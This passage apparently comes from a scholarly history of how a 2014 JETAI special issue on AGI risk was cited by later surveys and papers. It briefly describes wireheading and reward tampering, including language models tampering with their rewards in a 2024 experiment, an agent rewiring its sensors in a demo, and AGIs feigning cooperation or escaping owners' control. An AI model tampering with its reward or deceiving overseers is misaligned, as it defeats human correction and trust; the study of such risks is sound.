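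*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) makes more substantial use of Yampolskiy's paper. It takes up his comparison of wireheading with human addiction and his conclusion that wireheading in rational, self-improving systems is a real and open problem. It then treats harmful behaviour in AI agents as something like a psychological disorder, so that researchers could borrow the methods of psychopathology. However, Yampolskiy is one of its three authors, so this is weaker evidence of influence than a citation in work he didn't co-write.

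*AIXIjs* (2017), a browser-based demonstration of learning agents, calls wireheading an open and significant problem, as Yampolskiy did, but cites Omohundro's 2008 paper, Hibbard, and Everitt and Hutter instead of his paper. The demonstration includes a grid with one special tile. An agent that steps on it can alter its own sensors so that every observation carries a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>, far more than it could earn by following the rules. Stepping on the tile is therefore the rational choice for an agent that maximises reward.

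Substitution continued in work on language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), whose corresponding author was at the UK AI Security Institute, credits the concept to "Nick 2014", apparently a garbled reference to Nick Bostrom's book. It distinguishes wireheading from most other reward hacking, in which the system exploits a measure that works as designed but poorly captures what the designers intended. A better measure would help there, but a wireheading system interferes with the measuring process, so the remedy is an architecture in which the system does not control its reward and cannot gain control of it. This is close to Lenat's cure for Eurisko, and Yampolskiy's objections to that cure would have been relevant.

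By 2026, histories of reward hacking, the wider problem that includes wireheading, often start after 2014. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which uses theories from criminology to study reward hacking, dates its recognition as a practical problem to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). It then cites many experiments, including one from 2024 in which language models tampered with their rewards under constructed conditions. *Concrete Problems* cites Yampolskiy. Any influence he had on the 2026 paper through that citation is therefore indirect and limited to wireheading, since reward hacking has many other roots.

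### Predictions about AI

Armstrong and colleagues offer a method for judging claims about the future of AI. They sort claims into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and general statements about what AI must or cannot be like. They also identify what supports each claim, which may be anything from a causal model to the opinion of a non-expert. They then extract something testable from the claim. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible based on Gödel's theorem, which concerns statements that a formal system cannot prove about itself. They reduced his argument to a prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs.

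They also proposed testing the model behind a prediction by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law did well on this test because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it. Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next economic revolution from the dates of earlier ones, did badly because the industrial revolution could easily have come at another time.

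The case studies suggested that it is hard to pick reliable experts. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, would have looked like the most trustworthy forecast of its day but was wildly wrong. Dreyfus, a philosopher from outside the field, was very prescient. Volunteers who checked Ray Kurzweil's predictions found them surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

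Other writers were most likely to want the 2014 paper's finding that forecasts of when AI will arrive showed no convergence and no visible difference between experts and non-experts. But the paper only summarises this finding and refers readers to Armstrong and Sotala's "How We're Predicting AI" (2012), which analysed 95 such forecasts. Anyone who needed the data had good reason to cite the 2012 paper instead.

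The method may have been hard for others to adopt. The authors admitted that exposing hidden assumptions is "more an art than a science", and their case studies depend heavily on their own judgement. People who only wanted a date also had easier sources later on. Tegmark and Omohundro certainly knew the special issue, but they took their dates for AGI, 2027 or 2032 depending on the definition, from the forecasting site Metaculus.

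### Machine ethics and brain emulations

Brundage accepted that machine ethics could make good behaviour more likely in some situations. But he argued that it could not guarantee good behaviour, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any real agent, and the complexity of the world. For instance, a machine that tries to choose the action with the best consequences cannot calculate every consequence.

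No traced work from 2025 or 2026 uses Brundage's paper, though similar arguments are common. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, is valuable but inadequate, partly because anyone can misuse an AI that is free to download. This resembles Brundage's other point, that technical success would not secure good social outcomes, but they named Omohundro's paper, not Brundage's, as a source of their approach.

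In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) started from the uncertain moral status of emulated animals, since nobody knows whether a software copy of a mouse brain would feel pain. He proposed that researchers reason by analogy, assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would then need the same justification when the mouse is software. Wrongly treating an emulation as unfeeling could cause suffering in every copy that someone runs, which is much worse than wasting some effort on needless care for a program that feels nothing.

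Philosophers have continued to write about the ethics of emulated minds. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) deals with the ethics of creating them, which is close to Sandberg's question about how to treat them. No traced work from 2025 or 2026 takes its argument from Sandberg's JETAI paper, and the same is true of Brundage's.

### The other four papers

By June 2015, three of the remaining four papers, those by Ted Goertzel, Ben Goertzel, and Potapov and Rodionov, had one citation each, probably from the editorial. Kornai's paper had two, and the second is the only sign of early use of these four papers outside the editorial. The publisher's listing does not identify the citing work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites none of the four, although it covers related subjects, such as how an agent can learn what people value.

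Two papers in the issue dealt with questions that researchers kept asking. Ben Goertzel wanted an AGI to keep its original goals as it improved itself, and Kornai wanted to limit which goals a rational agent could have. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) gave a reason why goals might change even without a malfunction. If others can partly observe an AGI's utility function, the AGI may gain by changing it, because the new function could make its promises and threats more credible or help it resist blackmail. Goertzel's design would have to withstand that incentive as well as ordinary errors in self-improvement.

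## How surveys of catastrophic AGI risk used the issue

Newcomers to a field often start from a survey's references, so a survey can keep a little-read paper in circulation. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who both contributed to the 2014 issue, wrote the main early survey of catastrophic AGI risk, which cited three of the issue's nine papers. A 2018 review of the field by three other researchers cited one.

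### A survey by two contributors

MIRI published the first version of the survey as a technical report in 2013, and Müller's editorial cites it as the survey of the subject. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a post announcing the report, Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of what people had said about AGI risk. The report had 82 pages and more than 250 references. None of the issue's papers had appeared in JETAI yet, so the report could use them only in unpublished form.

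The journal version of *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) appeared in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The journal received it on 15 April 2014 and accepted it on 13 November, when all nine JETAI papers had been online for about six months.

Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the responses to AGI risk into three groups. Societal proposals include regulating research, banning it, or enhancing humans so they can keep up with machines. External constraints limit what an AGI can do, for instance by confining it to a sealed environment. Internal constraints are features of the AGI's design that give it safe motives or make it easier to control. They cited three papers from the special issue, all in the section on internal constraints.

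Only one of the three citations is to the issue itself. The survey cites Kornai's paper as a JETAI article, with volume and page numbers. That paper went online a month after Sotala and Yampolskiy submitted their survey, so those details must date from the revision. The survey cites Potapov and Rodionov's paper as a preprint on their group's website, with a file name that identifies it as an AGI-Impacts paper, and it cites a 2010 manuscript for Ben Goertzel's GOLEM design. JETAI had put both papers online a week before Sotala and Yampolskiy submitted the survey, but they did not update the references.

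The GOLEM citation was also misnumbered. Its number referred to a different essay by Goertzel, from 2004, until the journal corrected the reference list in May 2015.

### Kornai's argument in the survey

Of the three papers, Kornai's plays the largest part in an argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed it under "evolutionary invariants", traits that would survive competition among AGIs and lead them to treat humans well. J. S. Hall had proposed several, including long planning horizons and guaranteed honesty. Mark Waser expected sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative for game-theoretic reasons.

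Kornai's version relies on Gewirth's principle of generic consistency, which holds that any rational agent is logically bound to respect others' rights to freedom and well-being. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, Kornai suggests that if the principle is correct, AGIs would respect those rights in humans, and that AGIs that didn't would lose out to others that did.

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected all of these proposals. They argued that true altruism is not the best evolutionary strategy, because an agent does better by appearing cooperative when that helps it and being selfish when it can get away with it. They also argued that cooperation is a good strategy mainly between parties of similar power. They cited psychological research which found that people who feel powerful tend to devalue the less powerful, ignore social norms and feel less compassion for others' suffering. A group of AGIs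 might therefore cooperate with one another to exploit humans.

These are good objections to the claim about competition, but they do not address the claim about logic. If Gewirth's principle is a logical truth, it applies to an agent no matter how powerful the agent is. To answer Kornai fully, Sotala and Yampolskiy needed to find a flaw in the proof or show that an AGI could be very capable without being rational in Gewirth's sense, and they did neither. Elsewhere in the survey they cited Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but that cannot settle the matter because it is the thesis Kornai was trying to limit.

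### Learning values and preserving goals

Potapov and Rodionov's paper gets only one sentence, which describes how an AGI could gradually learn other agents' values as its understanding of the world improved. But that sentence appears in the section on value learning, which Sotala and Yampolskiy considered the most reliable long-term approach if it could be made to work.

Sotala and Yampolskiy built that section mostly on other people's proposals. Daniel Dewey's value learners assign probabilities to a range of utility functions that humans might have and look for the best match. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that an AGI working this out would have to behave safely from the beginning, or it could do vast damage before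 it understood its mistake. The same objection seems to apply to Potapov and Rodionov's gradual learner, but Sotala and Yampolskiy did not discuss that design in enough detail to raise it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy covered GOLEM under formal verification. GOLEM is a layer around an AGI system that allows only those changes it predicts will serve the system's original goal better. Goertzel argued that such a system would either keep its goals or stop acting. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it would be hard to state an AGI's goals precisely enough to verify anything about them. They noted that attackers have broken cryptographic protocols that had been proved secure, because the proofs made assumptions that were not true of the protocols in use. They still wanted researchers to try formal verification, since they saw no other way to become highly confident that a system is safe.

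### The six papers they left out

The survey's purpose explains much of its selection of papers from the issue. Sotala and Yampolskiy were collecting proposals for dealing with AGI risk, and only four of the nine papers mainly offer one. They cited three of these. The fourth, by Omohundro, proposes a staged approach to safe AI, for which they instead cited his 2012 book chapter. They cited that chapter four times. For his argument about instrumental drives, they cited his papers from 2007 and 2008.

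The other five papers assess forecasts, make forecasts, criticise machine ethics, review wireheading or discuss how to treat emulated brains. When the survey covered these subjects, the authors usually cited other work. On forecasting, they cited Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper for the poor record of experts and for one reason behind it, which is that someone who predicts an event decades away gets no quick feedback. On agents that tamper with their own rewards, they cited work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, and by Hibbard. Their long discussion of brain emulation cites several works by Sandberg, but it is about whether emulation would make humans safer, while his JETAI paper is about how to treat the emulations.

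Sotala co-wrote the JETAI paper on predictions and Yampolskiy wrote the one on wireheading, so they knew about both papers but cited neither.

In the survey's acknowledgements, Sotala and Yampolskiy thanked Müller, Omohundro, Armstrong, Brundage, Kornai, Potapov, Sandberg and both Goertzels for comments. Every paper in the issue therefore has an author who either wrote the survey or commented on it. Any of these people could have influenced the text without being cited, so a missing citation does not prove that a paper had no influence. But the acknowledgements are not evidence of the issue's influence either, because people in so small a field would probably have read one another's drafts even if the issue had not existed.

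The survey drew far more of its references from other collections. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited seven chapters of *Singularity Hypotheses* and nine articles from the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the Chalmers debate. This is partly because all of these were out by the end of 2012, before the first version of the survey. According to a note in the journal version, even *Superintelligence* came too late for the authors to take it properly into account.

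Sotala and Yampolskiy used one JETAI article more than any other, a 2000 article on artificial moral agents by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. They cited it five times, including in their discussions of Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

### The 2018 review

In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter set out to give newcomers accessible, current references. They described Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey as extensive but noted that the field had grown significantly since, and referred readers to it again for work on public policy. Readers who followed those references would still have found Kornai, Potapov and Rodionov, and GOLEM.

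Everitt and colleagues themselves cited only one paper from the issue, Brundage's, to support the statement that there is little consensus about which moral theory is right. The statement introduces a discussion of whether machine learning lets designers avoid choosing a theory. They thought it might do so only partially, because the choice of training data and learning algorithm could influence which theory the system ends up with. They did not mention Brundage's own conclusion, that machine ethics cannot guarantee good behaviour. Many works of moral philosophy could have supported the same statement, so the citation, though clear, is weak evidence of influence.

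Everitt and colleagues covered most of the issue's other subjects without citing its papers. In some cases newer work had simply gone further. Goertzel had wanted an AGI to keep its goals while improving itself. By 2018 Everitt and others had formalised the older argument that agents will not want to change their utility functions, and had found that it depends on three assumptions:

- The agent judges future scenarios by its current utility function.
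- It can predict how modifying itself would affect its later behaviour.
- The reward function does not itself favour such modifications.

Many ordinary reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, fail to meet the first or second assumption.

Research on reward tampering had also become more specific. Everitt and colleagues reported that agents are much less likely to hijack their reward signal if they plan with a model of the world and have a preprogrammed reward function. An agent that learns its reward function while operating may instead try to influence the data it learns from. Checking that data against several sources greatly reduces the incentive to do this. A reader in 2018 would have learned more about possible remedies from these results than from Yampolskiy's 2014 paper.

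The absence of Potapov and Rodionov is harder to explain, because their paper modifies AIXI, a model invented by Marcus Hutter, one of the review's three authors, and the review covers a good deal of safety research based on it. For learning human values, however, Everitt and colleagues turned to methods that researchers had already tried on working systems. In one, an agent learned aerobatic helicopter flight by observing a human pilot and eventually flew better than the pilot. In another, an agent learned a reward function from people's choices between short video clips of its behaviour. Potapov and Rodionov's model was not practical to run, so it would have been less useful to the machine learning researchers who were part of the review's intended audience.

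The two surveys used the issue's papers as follows:

| Survey | Year | Issue paper | Version cited | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2015 | Kornai | JETAI article | An argument that rational AGIs would respect human rights, which the survey rejects |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2015 | Potapov and Rodionov | Preprint | An example of value learning |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2015 | Ben Goertzel | 2010 manuscript on the same design | An example of preserving goals during self-improvement |
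| Everitt and colleagues | 2018 | Brundage | JETAI article | Support for the lack of consensus on moral theory |

No paper from the issue appears in both surveys. Both include Omohundro's ideas but cite only his earlier publications for them. Neither cites his paper in the issue, which was the most viewed of the issue's papers.

### Later reviews of AI risks

JETAI later published a review by Scott McLean and colleagues, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, online in 2021 and in print in 2023. They followed a standard procedure for systematic reviews and included sixteen peer-reviewed articles, from which they identified six kinds of risk: AGI escaping its owners' control, AGI with unsafe goals, unsafe development, AGI with poor ethics and values, inadequate management, and existential risk.

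A systematic review like this one is a poor test of influence because it includes whatever its search finds and its criteria allow. It can include papers that influenced no one and leave out influential books and technical reports. Sotala and Yampolskiy, by contrast, could cite a blog post or a manuscript because it contained a useful idea.

MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database first released in 2024 that collects risks from existing classifications, includes the categories from McLean and colleagues. Anything from the 2014 issue that reached the database by this route would have been selected and reworded at least twice. Such reviews had also widened in scope by then. A 2024 taxonomy by Risto Uuk and colleagues covers systemic risks from general-purpose AI, from environmental harm and discrimination to loss of control, and the concerns of the 2014 issue are only a small part of it.

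### JETAI as a venue for work on AGI risk

JETAI published at least two more papers on AGI risk after the issue, both in 2017. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees, diagrams showing how combinations of events can lead to a failure, to map ways a self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe. David Jilk and colleagues argued for AGI modelled on the human brain, because designers could then use what people know about human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training.

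Everitt and colleagues cited the paper by Jilk and colleagues but not the one by Barrett and Baum. They called the proposal controversial because a machine that only resembles a brain might lack the safeguards of an exact copy. Jilk and colleagues answered that proving anything about any kind of AGI will probably be hard.

With McLean and colleagues' review, that makes three papers in the seven years after the issue. They show that JETAI remained open to the subject, but not that the issue made it a regular venue. Better evidence would be a rise in the share of JETAI's articles on AGI risk after 2014, without a similar rise in comparable journals that had published no such issue. The comparison matters because interest in the subject was growing everywhere after *Superintelligence*. Statements from later authors that they chose the journal because of the issue would also help.

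*Physica Scripta* is a useful comparison because, as a physics journal, it would not be expected to specialise in AGI. Between 2014 and 2017 it published Baum's paper on risky emerging technologies, Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, and Sotala's paper on how quickly superintelligence could develop. That is as many papers as JETAI published in seven years. Sotala and Yampolskiy credited an event organised by the mathematician Olle Häggström with getting their survey formally published. So a personal connection mattered more for this survey than a journal's record on the subject, even though both authors had just published in JETAI.

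The next comparable collection appeared in the computing journal *Informatica*, which published a special issue on superintelligence in December 2017. Yampolskiy was one of its four guest editors. Five months later, Everitt and colleagues cited at least two of its papers. One was by Daniel Eth, who considered brain emulation probably the best path to safe AGI, and the other was by Sotala and Lukas Gloor, on the risk that superintelligence could cause suffering on a vast scale.
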